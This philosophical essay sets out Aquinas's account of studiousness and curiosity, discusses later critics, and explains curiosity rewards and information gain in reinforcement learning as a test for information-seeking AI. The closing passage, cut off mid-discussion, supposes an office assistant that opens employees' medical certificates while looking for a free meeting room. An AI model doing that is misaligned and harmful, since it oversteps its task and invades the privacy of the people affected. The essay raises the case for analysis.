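# Aquinas on studiousness and curiosity as a test for AI systems that seek information

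## Aquinas on the desire to know, and how machines are made to seek information

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), the Dominican friar who wrote the *Summa Theologiae*, treated studiousness as a virtue and curiosity as a vice. Studiousness (*studiositas* in Latin) is wanting knowledge in due measure and making the effort to get it. Curiosity (*curiositas*) is wanting knowledge in a disordered way. English speakers now use "curiosity" as a neutral or friendly word for interest in things, and Aquinas did not object to such interest, since he held that knowledge of the truth is good. He criticized people who sought it from bad motives, neglected their duties to pursue it or consulted the wrong sources.

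Engineers now build machines that seek information. A chatbot with a search tool queries the web, and a game-playing program may earn points during training for reaching a screen it failed to predict. The designers of such systems must decide what the system should look for, how long it should keep looking, which sources it may use and what the findings are for. Aquinas's list of the ways a desire for knowledge can go wrong covers many of the same questions, so it could serve as a test for these designs. He wrote about human beings, and whether a machine has a desire that could go wrong is a separate question, but the test must be stated exactly before anyone can apply it or reject it.

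Aquinas treats studiousness and curiosity in two consecutive questions of the *Summa*, numbers 166 and 167 in the second half of its second part. New Advent hosts the 1920 revision of the Dominican Fathers' English translation online, as *Question 166. Studiousness* and *Question 167. Curiosity*. A "question" in the *Summa* is a topic, divided into articles. In each article, Aquinas first presents objections to the view he will defend, then cites an authority against them and gives his own answer. He ends by replying to the objections one by one, and much of the doctrine is in these replies.

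### Why studiousness is a moral virtue

Aquinas took from Aristotle a division between intellectual virtues, such as wisdom and science, which make a person good at grasping truth, and moral virtues, such as courage and temperance, which make a person good at wanting and choosing. Studiousness is a virtue about knowledge, so it seems to belong with the intellectual virtues. Aquinas raises this objection against himself in article 2 of question 166, arguing that studiousness should have nothing to do with temperance because knowledge belongs to the part of the soul that knows and the moral virtues belong to the part that desires.

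Aquinas laid the groundwork for this reply in Article 1, where he defines study as the keen application of the mind to something (*vehementem applicationem mentis ad aliquid* in aquinas.cc's bilingual text, *Question 166 Studiousness*). A mind can apply itself to a thing only by knowing it, so study concerns knowledge first and other activities second, as far as knowledge guides them. The word "study" fits a greedy man's pursuit of wealth because he has to learn the skills of worldly business to get rich.

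The English word "studiousness" may be too narrow for what Aquinas meant. Reichberg, in *Studiositas, The Virtue of Attention*, analyses the definition word by word and concludes that *studium* covers any voluntary use of the mind, whether through the senses or the intellect, for theory or for practice. Manual work counts too if it takes concentration. He proposes "heightened attention" or "concentration" as better translations, and on that reading studiousness is the virtue of attending to whatever deserves attention. The text supports his proposal, since question 167 also discusses people who watch animals and pry into their neighbours' lives, which nobody would call study in the academic sense.

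Aquinas answers the objection by saying that the appetite commands the power of knowing. "Appetite" is his general term for the power by which a being tends towards what it takes as good, and in human beings the rational appetite is the will. Knowledge therefore involves two goods. The first is a true estimate of each thing, which belongs to the act of knowing and is the concern of the intellectual virtues. The second belongs to the appetite, and consists in directing the power of knowing in the right way and to the right things. Someone who works through a proof correctly when they should be doing something else achieves the first good but not the second. Studiousness concerns the second good, so Aquinas counts it among the moral virtues.

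The claim that the will commands the intellect comes from an earlier part of the *Summa*, online as New Advent's *Question 9. That which moves the will*. Aquinas distinguishes there between whether a power acts and what it does when it acts. For example, a person may or may not be using their sight, and when they are, they may see white or black. The will determines whether a person uses a power, but what the power then grasps depends on its object. When a person seeks knowledge, the will therefore directs where they look but doesn't determine what is there.

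Aquinas gives the will authority over the other powers because it aims at good in general, which includes the particular good of each power. He compares the will to the leader of an army, who intends the order of the whole and commands the captains, who each intend the order of one company. Truth is the good of the intellect, and in reply to an objection in the same article, Aquinas says that it is one of the particular goods included in the universal good. By extension, the intellect could pursue truth well without serving the person's overall good.

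The whole doctrine depends on this step. If truth is the highest good and answers to no other, or if people do not direct their own attention, then wanting to know cannot be a vice. Anyone who accepts that attention is at least partly voluntary, and that there are goods besides knowledge, has granted most of what Aquinas needs.

### Restraint and keenness

For Aquinas, temperance keeps natural desires from running to excess. Just as the body naturally desires the pleasures of food and sex, the soul naturally desires to know, a point for which he cites the opening line of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Studiousness moderates the desire to know, so he calls it a "potential part" of temperance, meaning a secondary virtue that follows the pattern of the main one but applies to something different.

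Aquinas classes studiousness under modesty. In New Advent's *Question 160. Modesty*, he reserves temperance in the strict sense for the pleasures of touch, where restraint is hardest, and uses "modesty" for moderation where restraint is less difficult. Modesty covers four matters: the mind's striving for excellence, moderated by humility; the desire for knowledge, moderated by studiousness; bodily movement; and outward show, such as dress. The desire to know therefore ranks among the weaker passions. Reichberg writes that the appetite for knowledge easily tends to excess because knowing is pleasant, which may be true but is slightly at odds with that ranking.

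Aquinas usually follows Aristotle, but he sides with Plato in placing the desire to know under temperance, and Reichberg credits Augustine's influence for this. Aristotle, as Reichberg points out, had explicitly kept the pleasures of learning outside the scope of moderation. In Plato's *Republic*, however, Socrates scolds himself for running on to further questions before settling what justice is, comparing himself to a glutton at a banquet who snatches at each new dish before he has enjoyed the last.

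Aquinas raises an obvious difficulty with this classification in the third objection of article 2. Temperance takes its name from holding back, whereas studiousness takes its from applying oneself. The natural opposite of studiousness would therefore seem to be laziness about study, and curiosity would seem to be more of the same virtue. Isidore of Seville, a seventh-century bishop and encyclopedist, had even explained "studious" as meaning curious about studies.

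Aquinas replies that people have contrary inclinations about knowledge. The soul inclines them to want it, so they need restraint to avoid seeking it immoderately. The body inclines them to avoid the trouble of learning, so they also need a certain keenness. Studiousness includes both the restraint, which makes it a part of temperance, and the keenness, which gives it its name.

Aquinas considers restraining the desire to know more essential to studiousness (*essentialius*, in the Latin on aquinas.cc) than overcoming the body's reluctance to make the effort of learning. Studiousness is a virtue about knowledge, and the desire to know has knowledge as its object, so the virtue concerns that desire directly. The effort of learning is only an obstacle to knowledge, so a virtue that overcomes it concerns knowledge indirectly, as removing a barrier concerns what lies behind it. This argument is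 about definition, and it doesn't support the idea that too much desire for knowledge is more common or more harmful than too little. A schoolteacher could accept it and still spend the whole day helping students overcome the body's reluctance.

Aquinas doesn't name the vice opposed to keenness. Reichberg calls it intellectual indolence and describes the keen side of studiousness as intellectual courage. He also extends that side to other difficulties, such as the pressure to go along with prevailing opinion, whereas Aquinas mentions only bodily reluctance in his article. But Aquinas himself treats studiousness as both restraint and keenness, so inquiring less is not always better, and someone who never looks anything up is not studious even though they avoid curiosity.

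### When the pursuit of a good thing goes wrong

Question 167 opens with good arguments that the desire for knowledge cannot be sinful. Knowledge perfects the human mind, comes from God and makes people like God, and wanting a good thing is no sin. Aristotle taught that a thing good in itself admits no excess. Jerome observed that Daniel and his companions, who had refused the king's meat and wine, would not have agreed to learn the wisdom of the Babylonians if philosophy were sinful.

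Aquinas holds that knowledge of the truth is, strictly speaking, good. It can be evil only "accidentally", by which he means through something that accompanies it but is not part of it. He names two such things, taking pride in what one knows and using it in order to sin. He judges the desire for knowledge and the effort to pursue it separately, and these can be right or wrong.

The desire to know goes wrong, first, when a person pursues knowledge for the sake of the evil attached to it. Some people study so that they can be proud of their learning. Aquinas quotes Augustine on people who explore the whole physical world keenly but know nothing of God, and who grow so proud that they imagine they live in the heavens they argue about. Others study in order to sin, and here Aquinas quotes Jeremiah on men who taught their tongues to speak lies. In these cases the purpose may be the only thing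 wrong with the inquiry, as when a forger patiently studies paper and ink.

Aquinas then turns to cases in which the desire to know or the study is itself disordered, though the person has no further wicked purpose. The four disorders belong to this group.

Aquinas's replies to the first two objections explain how a desire for knowledge can be wrong. The first objection is that a good thing admits no excess. He answers that the human good does consist in knowing truth, but the highest human good is perfect knowledge of the highest truth, God, rather than knowledge of just any truth. A desire for particular truths can therefore be misdirected. The second objection is that wanting a good thing cannot be a sin. He answers that knowledge can be good while people misuse it or want it in a disordered way, because "even the desire for good should be regulated in due manner." Only the first reply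 depends on his theology. The second also applies to ordinary goods such as food, which people can want too much. In reply to the third objection, he grants that philosophy is in itself lawful and commendable, and he blames only those philosophers who use it to attack the faith.

### The four disorders

Aquinas numbers the disorders and gives them no titles. Convenient short names are wrong priority, unlawful source, no due end, and beyond capacity.

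Wrong priority occurs when a less useful study draws a person away from one he has a duty to pursue. The example comes from a letter in which Jerome complains about priests who leave the gospels and the prophets to read stage-plays and sing the love songs of pastoral poems. Reichberg adds a better one from Aquinas's early commentary on the *Sentences*, the standard theological textbook of the time, in which a judge is so absorbed in geometry that he fails to get through his cases. Geometry is a worthy study in itself, but the judge does wrong because he owes his attention to others.

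Priorities are wrong in Aquinas's sense when a less useful study displaces one that is a duty. The Latin in aquinas.cc's *Question 167 Curiosity* says that the displaced study falls on the person *ex necessitate*. Modern applications tend to overlook this second condition. In *Studiositas and Curiositas*, Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz (2022) look for Aquinas's disorders in present-day universities. Their examples of wrong priority are humanities scholars who ignore pressing social problems in favour of topics that interest only other specialists. That may be a fair criticism of the humanities, but to make it a case of wrong priority, someone would have to show that the scholars are obliged to work on those problems, as the judge is obliged to hear the case.

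An unlawful source is a teacher one is not permitted to learn from. Aquinas's example is people who try to learn the future from demons. He calls this superstitious curiosity and quotes Augustine's suggestion that it may have kept the philosophers from the faith. The fault lies in consulting demons, since a person who learned about next year's harvest by observing the weather would do nothing wrong, even if they learned the same thing.

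It is harder to say what follows for less exotic sources. Reichberg raises the case of data that Nazi scientists obtained through cruel experiments on prisoners, but leaves open whether the moral guilt of the source should bar later scientists from using them. The case differs from Aquinas's example of a diviner who takes instruction from a demon, because the wrong lies in how the knowledge was first obtained, and people who read the data today do not take instruction from the experimenters in that way. Reichberg also connects the disorder of learning from the wrong source with the social side of learning. People acquire most of what they know from others, and Aquinas has a separate virtue for doing that well, *docilitas*, a readiness to take instruction. He considers refusing to learn from anyone as much a fault as learning from the wrong source.

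The disorder of no due end occurs when someone wants to know the truth about creatures without directing that knowledge to its due end, "namely, the knowledge of God". "Creatures" means everything God made, so it includes everything natural science studies. Aquinas again quotes Augustine, who says that people who study creatures should not exercise an empty and perishable curiosity but should climb towards things that last for ever.

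Reichberg argues that this leaves room for physics. Aquinas devotes several chapters of the *Summa contra Gentiles* to explaining why the careful study of creatures is praiseworthy. The fault lies in the will, not in mistaken theology or ignorance about God as creator. A person commits it by seeking complete satisfaction for the mind in the endless variety of natural phenomena. Reichberg compares this person to a miser, who looks for unlimited satisfaction in piling up limited goods. On that reading, even a devout astronomer could have the vice. Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz apply the disorder more broadly, to universities that deny or avoid the theological side of reality. This shifts the emphasis from what a researcher ultimately wants to what an institution teaches. Reichberg's reading is closer to Aquinas's article, which is about appetite.

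Study goes beyond capacity when a person tries to know truths above his own intelligence. Aquinas objects that people who do so easily fall into error. He cites the warning in the biblical book of Sirach not to seek things too high for oneself, and its remark that many have been deceived by their own guesses about such things. The Latin phrase on aquinas.cc is *supra proprii ingenii facultatem*, above the capacity of one's *own* talent, so the limit depends on the person, and a subject beyond a beginner may be ordinary work for his teacher.

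Reichberg notes that Aquinas gives no example, and that the disorder is akin to pride, since the proud man hopes to reach something beyond his strength. Aquinas condemns trying to learn by one's own intellect what it cannot reach, and the false conclusions that follow, but he does not tell people to avoid difficult subjects. At the start of the *Summa* he answers an objection drawn from the same passage of Sirach. In the translation on CCEL, an online library of Christian classics, he says that people should not use reason to seek what lies beyond human knowledge, but that God reveals such things and people should accept them by faith. He is more encouraging in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where he says, in the English version titled *Of God and His Creatures*, that even very imperfect knowledge of the noblest objects gives the soul a very high perfection.

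The university cases that Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz discuss show how easily this disorder combines with others. They describe researchers who publish on a striking number of topics without studying any in depth, and who take on projects above their abilities to win funding or out of ambition. A researcher who overreaches for money has a bad motive as well as too little ability. Aquinas would put the motive in the earlier group, with people who study out of pride, and would class only the overreaching as study beyond one's capacity, since even an honest amateur with no ambition can do that.

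The four cases have no single cause, and Aquinas gives no formula for deriving them. A breach of duty, a forbidden teacher, a missing purpose and an overestimate of one's own powers have in common only that each is a fault in how someone pursues the truth. Aquinas is also unspecific about what anyone should study, when, and how much. Reichberg thinks this is deliberate, because moral science cannot direct particular actions and must leave them to prudence, the virtue of judging well in the case at hand. The disorders describe ways an inquiry can go wrong, but they do not rank the inquiries that avoid them.

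### Watching, prying and the dog that chased the hare

Article 2 extends the vice to the senses. According to Aquinas, sense knowledge has two proper uses. It helps humans and other animals maintain their bodies by letting them notice what would harm or feed them, and it gives the human intellect material for theory or practice. Using the senses in an orderly way for either purpose is virtuous studiousness. Looking or listening becomes sinful when it serves nothing useful and distracts a person from some useful thought, or when it serves something harmful.

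Aquinas takes his example of the useless kind from Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in North Africa. In *The Confessions of St. Augustin*, Augustine admits that although he no longer goes to the circus to see a dog chase a hare, a chase he happens to pass in the open country may distract him from a serious thought. His mind turns toward it while he rides on, a detail that Aquinas leaves out of his quotation. At home, a lizard catching flies or a spider wrapping up its prey has the same effect. Augustine goes on from the spider to praise the Creator, but he writes that "it is one thing to get up quickly, and another not to fall," and he does not excuse himself, because praise was not what first caught his attention.

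The judge vigorously applies his mind to geometry when he should be attending to something else, whereas the hare catches Augustine's attention without his choosing it. If study is a keen and voluntary application of the mind, as Aquinas describes it in question 166, article 1, Augustine's fault must lie in letting the distraction continue. His own account fits this, since he says he stays absorbed unless God quickly shows him his weakness.

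The harmful kind includes looking at a woman in order to lust after her, and inquiring into other people's doings in order to run them down. In his reply to the third objection, Aquinas adds that the same inquiry can be praiseworthy. A person may watch others so that their good deeds spur him on, or so as to correct a neighbour who does wrong, provided he keeps to charity and to "the duty of one's position." It is sinful when he does it to despise them, to disparage them or merely to disturb them to no purpose. Whether it is wrong to learn a fact about a neighbour therefore depends on what the person means to do with it and whether he has any business knowing it.

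Aquinas also has to explain why curiosity of the senses is a separate vice, when lust and gluttony already cover the pleasures of the senses. He replies that lust and gluttony concern the pleasure of using things one can touch, while curiosity concerns the pleasure of knowing through any of the senses. He cites Augustine, who observes that people seeking pleasure go after what is beautiful, melodious, fragrant, savoury or soft, while people moved by curiosity will go after even the opposite, to try it out. For example, people flock to see a mangled corpse and turn pale at it. This shows that people can want to find something out even when it is unpleasant and of no use.

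A second objection is that watching shows is not wrong, since people naturally enjoy seeing things represented. Aquinas answers that it becomes sinful when what a person sees makes him prone to lust or cruelty, but he does not criticize the enjoyment itself.

Augustine's chapter is harsher than Aquinas's use of it. It lists inquiry into the hidden powers of nature alongside magic and the theatre, and says that knowing these powers brings no benefit and that people seek to know them only for the sake of knowing. Aquinas keeps the vocabulary but narrows the charge to knowledge that people fail to direct to its due end. How far the two men differ is debatable. *Curiosity*, an article comparing Augustine with the twentieth-century theologian Bernard Lonergan, argues that Augustine did not simply equate the vice of curiosity with an unrestricted desire to know.

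### The terms for machines

A machine needs something to make it seek information, and in many systems this comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The program that chooses what to do is the *agent*, and everything it deals with is its environment. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation *oₜ*, takes an action *aₜ* and receives a number, the *reward* *rₜ*. For example, the agent could be a small robot in a hallway with four doors, whose designer gives it 10 points for finding a key.

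The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing. It gives the probability of each action after each observation:

π(a | o) = the probability of taking action *a* after observing *o*

If π(left door | hallway) = 0.7, the robot goes left seven times in ten. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect, usually with a discount for delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

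With γ = 0.9, a key worth 10 points that the robot finds at the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the total. The total includes no term for knowledge. If the designer rewards only the key, the robot learns to read the sign on the wall only if reading it leads to more keys.

*Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, in order to find out what they do. The simplest method takes the best-looking action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks among all the actions at random. With four doors, the best-looking one then has the probability

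1 − ε + ε/4

which for ε = 0.1 comes to 0.925, and leaves 0.025 for each of the other three. This works when rewards are easy to stumble on. Suppose instead that the key lies behind ten hallways in a row, each with four doors of which only one leads on. A robot that chooses at random gets through all ten about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), and until it does so it receives no reward and has nothing to learn from.

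Designers can deal with that by adding a second source of points. A *curiosity reward* pays the agent for meeting what is new, surprising or informative, whether or not it helps with the task:

r = r_task + β · r_curiosity

β sets how much the curiosity reward counts. One version measures surprise as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent's predictive model gave to what the agent observed. If the model gave a room with a red carpet a probability of 1/8, finding one gives a surprise of 3 bits, and with β = 0.1 the robot receives 0.3 points even if there is no key in the room. The word "curiosity" in "curiosity reward" has its modern, neutral sense and does not name a vice.

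Two quantities from information theory make "surprising" and "informative" exact, and they are easy to confuse. *Entropy* is the average surprise of an uncertain outcome. For an outcome *X* whose possible values *x* have probabilities *p(x)*,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its usual result surprises nobody.

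*Information gain* measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. "Beliefs" means the probabilities that the agent assigns to rival hypotheses *h*. After an observation *o* the agent updates them by Bayes' rule, P(h | o) = P(o | h) P(h) / P(o), and the gain is the distance between the new probabilities and the old ones:

IG(o) = Σ P(h | o) log₂ [ P(h | o) / P(h) ]

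Suppose an agent has a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If a toss comes up tails, that rules out a two-headed coin, so the probability that the coin is fair rises from 1/2 to 1 and the agent gains 1 bit. If it comes up heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises only from 1/2 to 2/3, and the gain is about 0.08 bits. The probability of heads is 3/4, so the agent's expected gain before the toss is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.31 bits.

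If the agent already knows for certain that the coin is fair, each toss still has an entropy of 1 bit but gives an information gain of zero. A reward for surprise would keep the agent tossing the coin indefinitely, while a reward for information gain would give it no reason to toss the coin even once.

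## Whether the test is sound and whether it can apply to a machine

An agent that keeps tossing a coin it already knows to be fair is wasting its time. Saying that it has the vice of curiosity is a much stronger claim, and is open to two objections. The first is that many people would deny that curiosity is a vice. The second is that a machine, on most accounts, has no desires, so it can hardly have a disordered desire for knowledge.

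### The "trial" of curiosity

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1983), in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, gives eleven chapters to what he calls the "trial" of theoretical curiosity, the interest people take in knowledge of the world for its own sake. According to the summary in *Hans Blumenberg* (2007), a post on the Gypsy Scholar blog, ancient thinkers were more or less neutral about curiosity, medieval thinkers condemned it as a vice, and modern thinkers praise it as a virtue.

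Medieval writers condemned curiosity for different reasons. According to *Hans Blumenberg, The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (2008), a chapter summary on the Dilettante Scholar blog, theologians such as the eleventh-century monk Peter Damian saw the regularity of nature as obedience to an order that God could withdraw at any time. They attacked curiosity because it led people to assert their own reason. The scholastics then took up Aristotle, who held that the desire to know is natural, and a natural desire is awkward to condemn outright. Aquinas offers one solution by keeping curiosity as a vice and giving legitimate inquiry its own name, studiousness.

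First Things' *Epistemology of ingratitude* quotes Blumenberg's account of how the trial of curiosity ended: with Bacon, Kepler and above all Leibniz, knowledge "justifies itself; it does not owe thanks for itself to God". Blumenberg was defending the modern age against Karl Löwith, who had argued that the idea of progress is a secular version of the Christian hope for the end of history. Blumenberg replied that the idea came partly from science, once researchers replaced the fixed authority of Aristotle with long-term cooperation guided by a method. If modern inquiry has its own foundations, it doesn't need a theological justification.

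This history is a weaker objection to Aquinas than it looks. It explains how educated Europeans stopped thinking that knowledge needs an end beyond itself, but people can abandon a belief without refuting it. Even if knowledge justifies itself, that removes only one of the four disorders, the lack of a due end. It does not excuse the judge who studies geometry while his cases wait, since people's time is as limited now as it was in the Middle Ages. Blumenberg himself remarks that the complaint about wasted time seems superficial but repeats the old charge, because someone who asks theoretical questions without restraint behaves as though his time had no limit.

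Antiquity was also less neutral than the blog's summary suggests. *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* (Manson, 2012) describes an essay by the Greek moralist Plutarch against people who pry into their neighbours' bedrooms and go to the "monster-market" to stare at deformed slaves. Plutarch objected that such people are spiteful and intrusive. His objection does not depend on Christian doctrine, and a modern reader can share it.

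### How much of the dispute is about the word

Modern defenders of curiosity often use the word for something that Aquinas also praised. The philosopher Elias Baumgarten, in *Curiosity as a Moral Virtue* (2001), treats it as a disposition to want to know more, and points out that the word comes from the Latin *cura*, care or concern. Taking an interest in a friend's life is a kind of care, and a person who never wonders about his friends lacks something morally as well as intellectually. Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz, who side with Aquinas, make the same point about *cura* and distinguish curiosity as natural attention to things from curiosity as a vice.

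Tabaczek (2024) notes in *Virtuous AI?* that present-day philosophers list curiosity among the intellectual virtues when it means studiousness, and among the intellectual vices when it means an attraction to unwholesome things.

A better check is to set aside the word "curiosity" and compare the cases each side condemns. In *Why We Should Be Curious about Each Other*, Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies defend curiosity as a disposition to attain new and worthwhile information. They say it fails to be a virtue when the person has the wrong motive, seeks information that is not worthwhile, or uses improper means. Aquinas condemns all three, as study for the sake of pride or sin, looking that serves no use, and learning from a forbidden source. The two accounts therefore agree about many actual people, even though one praises curiosity and the other condemns it.

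People who count curiosity as a virtue still disagree with Aquinas about where the burden of justification lies. They tend to presume that an inquiry is acceptable until something goes wrong with it, while Aquinas holds that the desire for any good needs regulating from the start.

The Catholic theologian Paul Griffiths has a further, substantive disagreement with the defenders. In *Intellectual Appetite* (2009), he describes the curious person as someone who wants to own knowledge as a private possession under his control. The studious person wants to share in the things he knows, which he receives as gifts that others may also enjoy. Aquinas does not make this distinction in question 167, and the closest he comes is the scholar who takes pride in his learning. Griffiths's account also relies on a giver, but a reader without his faith can accept part of it, because knowledge does not run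 out when people share it. A scholar who would be sorry to find that everyone already knew his result wants something besides the knowledge. The company that runs a program may care very much who else has the facts it stores, but the program does not, so it is hard to see what in the program would correspond to the scholar's desire.

Opposition to curiosity need not be religious. Martin Heidegger, the twentieth-century German philosopher, wrote in *Being and Time* that curiosity seeks to know "just in order to have known". McMullin, in *Curiouser and Curiouser*, defends him against the prevailing view that curiosity is a virtue. She argues that the curiosity he describes is a misunderstanding of oneself and the world that comes largely from impatience, arrogance and fear.

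Manson makes the most useful secular case because he specifies what can be wrong with an inquiry. He rejects the suggestion that curiosity is a "dead" vice, one that lapsed for most people when they gave up the theology behind it. He says that philosophers who write about intellectual virtue have looked almost entirely at traits that help people acquire knowledge, and have neglected the virtue of not trying to find out.

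Manson's examples separate what a person wants to know from how he finds it out and what he wants it for. A man who swallows a substance to learn whether it is poisonous chooses a bad method, since he could have looked the answer up. Two chemists may investigate whether a compound causes pain for different purposes, one to check a cancer drug for side effects and the other to supply torturers. A man who means to raise money for a children's hospital, but spends his evenings reading about his friends online, gives up something more important than what he learns. Manson also considers the social setting, using the example of a guest at a child's funeral who asks the grieving father what a porcelain figurine is worth.

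Manson thinks the content of the knowledge matters most in cases of privacy. He imagines a busybody who breaks into his neighbour's home, reads his diary and learns that he has cancer. The busybody would have done nothing wrong if a gossip had told him unasked, or if he had seen the neighbour leave a cancer ward in distress. A police officer who reads the diary during a murder investigation does so deliberately but has a justification. Aquinas reached a similar conclusion about prying by considering the inquirer's purpose and position. Manson instead argues that people need some control over facts about themselves to have intimacy, trust and friendship.

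Three of the four disorders have secular support of this kind. Opportunity cost covers much of wrong priority, and the distinction between methods and facts covers unlawful sources. For study beyond one's capacity, Manson cites what Lorraine Code calls epistemic prudence, which includes a sense of one's own limitations. He offers nothing that corresponds to the fourth disorder, the lack of a due end. He thinks reading celebrity magazines in one's spare time is perfectly all right, because a balanced life has room for idleness.

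### The due end for a reader without Aquinas's God

Aquinas's due end, the knowledge of God, is unusual because it is itself knowledge, so a botanist who directs her work towards it has not made botany a tool for something else. A reader who does not accept this end has to find a substitute or drop the disorder that depends on it from the list.

One substitute is the human good, which would make an inquiry disordered if it serves no human good. This version depends on whether knowledge is itself a human good. If it is, every discovery serves the human good to some extent and nobody could commit the fault. If it is not, only useful knowledge passes, and a number theorist with no application in view commits the same fault as a gossip. Most people would say that knowledge is one human good among several and that some knowledge is worth more than other knowledge. That seems right, but then the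 fault lies in giving a lesser good the time that a greater one needed. The disorder of no due end becomes a looser version of wrong priority, because it drops Aquinas's condition that the neglected study be a duty.

A secular reader can keep something closer to the original. Manson quotes the philosopher Thomas Hibbs, who says the curious person treats a partial and subordinate object of the mind as if it were the whole and the highest. This description resembles Reichberg's comparison with the miser. It identifies the fault as a pattern in which no amount of discovery would ever be enough and each discovery serves only the next. A person can recognize that pattern without naming a highest good, but this secular version lacks Aquinas's theological reason for thinking that finite discoveries cannot satisfy.

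For a machine, another substitute for the human good is the purpose of its principal, the person or organization it acts for. If a traveller asks an assistant for the next train to Leeds and it reads up on the history of railway signalling, the reading doesn't help the traveller. This standard is much easier to apply than the human good, because an observer can compare what the system looked up with the request. Actual designs already contain purposes and permission rules of this sort.

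The drawback is that a principal's purpose may be wicked. The chemist who works for the torturers keeps strictly to his employer's purpose, so on this version his inquiry has its due end. Aquinas would condemn him on a different ground, as a man who studies in order to sin, so anyone who adopts the principal's purpose must also examine whether that purpose is good. A principal's purpose is not final either, since the traveller wants the train for some further reason. A system may also have several principals who want different things, such as a company that runs a chatbot and a customer who uses it. The workable arrangement is to take the principal's purpose as the immediate end and the human good as a check on it. This gives a clear answer about the railway history but very little guidance about an open-ended research system, whose principal may simply have asked it to find out something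 interesting.

The substitutes also make the standard for disorder stricter for machines than for people. Manson defends idle reading on the grounds that relaxation is part of a good human life. Nobody has shown that a program benefits from rest, so any benefit from a machine's idle searching would have to go to a person.

### Why Tabaczek and Xu deny machines human virtue

For Aquinas, studiousness and curiosity are conditions of the appetite, and a program may have no appetite. Most of the literature on this question is about virtue, but a thing that cannot have a virtue cannot have the opposite vice either, just as a stone is neither brave nor cowardly.

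Tabaczek, who teaches at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome, begins with the most generous definition of virtue he can construct. This "thin" definition treats a virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power, which makes the agent better at what it does. He imagines a program that corrects text from a standard dictionary and learns through training to recognize irregular verbs and words outside the dictionary. The program has acquired a stable disposition that improves its work. Its maker gave it its goal, but the thin definition does not require an agent to choose its own goals.

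Aquinas puts human virtue in reason, or the mind, and Tabaczek, following him, grounds the mind in an immaterial soul. Moral virtue also involves the emotions, and Aquinas says that in some matters, including temperance, it is chiefly about the passions. Studiousness belongs to temperance, so the common objection that computers have no passions applies to it, and Tabaczek takes that objection seriously. Human beings can also discover their ultimate end and freely choose it, whereas a program's goal-directedness comes from its engineers. Tabaczek borrows the biologists' word "teleonomy" for behaviour that is goal-directed because a program runs it.

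Some of his supporting evidence is out of date. He quotes a claim from a 2022 encyclopedia article that the most articulate computers could not meaningfully debate a sharp toddler, but chatbots have since improved beyond that. This does little damage to his case, since he acknowledges that rapid progress could easily overturn such arguments. His main argument is about what sort of thing a computer is, so better performance does not affect it. A reader who does not believe in immaterial souls will not find that argument decisive.

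Tabaczek concedes that one could attribute appetites, in the broad sense, even to inanimate objects, including AI, which bears directly on curiosity. An appetite in this sense is a thing's inclination towards what accords with its nature, and the thing need not know why it has that inclination. The concession fits awkwardly with the rest of his article, where he classes an AI system as an artifact, an aggregate of parts with no unity of its own, whose direction towards a goal is accidental. A plant grows towards light because of what it is, but it is much less clear what would accord with the nature of a computer that plays chess and then sorts invoices.

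He concludes that no machine could have properly human virtues but that it might have analogues, which one could call "machine" prudence or "machine" temperance if one defines each carefully. He explains machine prudence with the example of a medical system that recommends therapy for a particular patient, but he only names machine temperance. He doesn't discuss a machine form of studiousness, although he suspects that AI could have some of the traits on the modern lists that include curiosity.

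The theologian Ximian Xu reaches a similar conclusion from a narrower case. *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (Xu 2024) considers a proposed "Socratic" moral adviser, a program that would leave moral decisions to its user but ask questions about them, such as whether the user has noticed a contradiction. Xu argues that such a program has neither the mind in which virtue must reside nor God as its ultimate end. He adds that God infuses some virtues directly into human beings, and that engineers cannot reproduce these with models and algorithms, which are measurable. This last argument matters less for studiousness, an ordinary moral virtue that people can acquire by practice.

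Xu grants that the adviser can have "delegated virtues". If its designers give it the purpose of helping people become virtuous, its questions have some of that virtue. He borrows Sarah Lumbreras's distinction between delegating by trusting somebody who shares one's values and delegating by giving instructions detailed enough to cover every situation that might arise. Xu puts AI in the second group. That suits a program whose author wrote out each rule, but it poorly describes a system that learned by trial and error from a score. The designer of the hallway robot specified 10 points for a key but never wrote down what to do at each door, and the gap between what she specified and what the robot learned to do matters a good deal when something goes wrong.

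### The arrow, the clock and the hound

Aquinas says in the *Summa* (I-II, q. 1, a. 2) that everything that acts does so for an end, but that beings with reason move themselves to their end because they are masters of their own actions. Things without reason do not grasp an end as an end, so something else must direct them to it, as an archer directs an arrow to a target.

He returns to the arrow in question 13 of the same part, where he asks whether animals make choices. In one objection, a hound chasing a stag comes to a place where three roads meet. The hound sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, so it seems to have reasoned by elimination.

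Aquinas replies that when reason moves a thing, its movement shows the order of that reason, even if the thing has no reason itself. An arrow flies straight at the target as if it could steer, and he says the same order appears in clocks and all other machines that people make. He holds that God's art orders animals as human art orders clocks, so a hound can behave cleverly without choosing anything. His evidence is that all animals of one nature act in the same way.

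Aquinas's hound seeks information as it tracks a stag, and it does very well when measured by information gain. Suppose the stag is equally likely to have taken any of three roads and the hound's nose never errs. If the hound finds no scent on the first road, the probability of each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2, a gain of log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. If it finds none on the second, the probability of the third rises from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. The two sniffs together give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is all the information needed to identify the road. A third sniff would add nothing, and the hound doesn't take it. Its search is proportionate to its purpose and stops at the right moment, yet Aquinas denies that the hound chooses anything. A well-ordered search therefore doesn't prove studiousness, and by the same reasoning a badly ordered search doesn't prove curiosity.

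### Three replies, and what follows from each

Suppose a firm gives an assistant program access to its shared files and asks it to find a free meeting room. While searching, the program opens several employees' medical certificates, which have nothing to do with rooms. The word "curiosity" can be applied to this in three ways.

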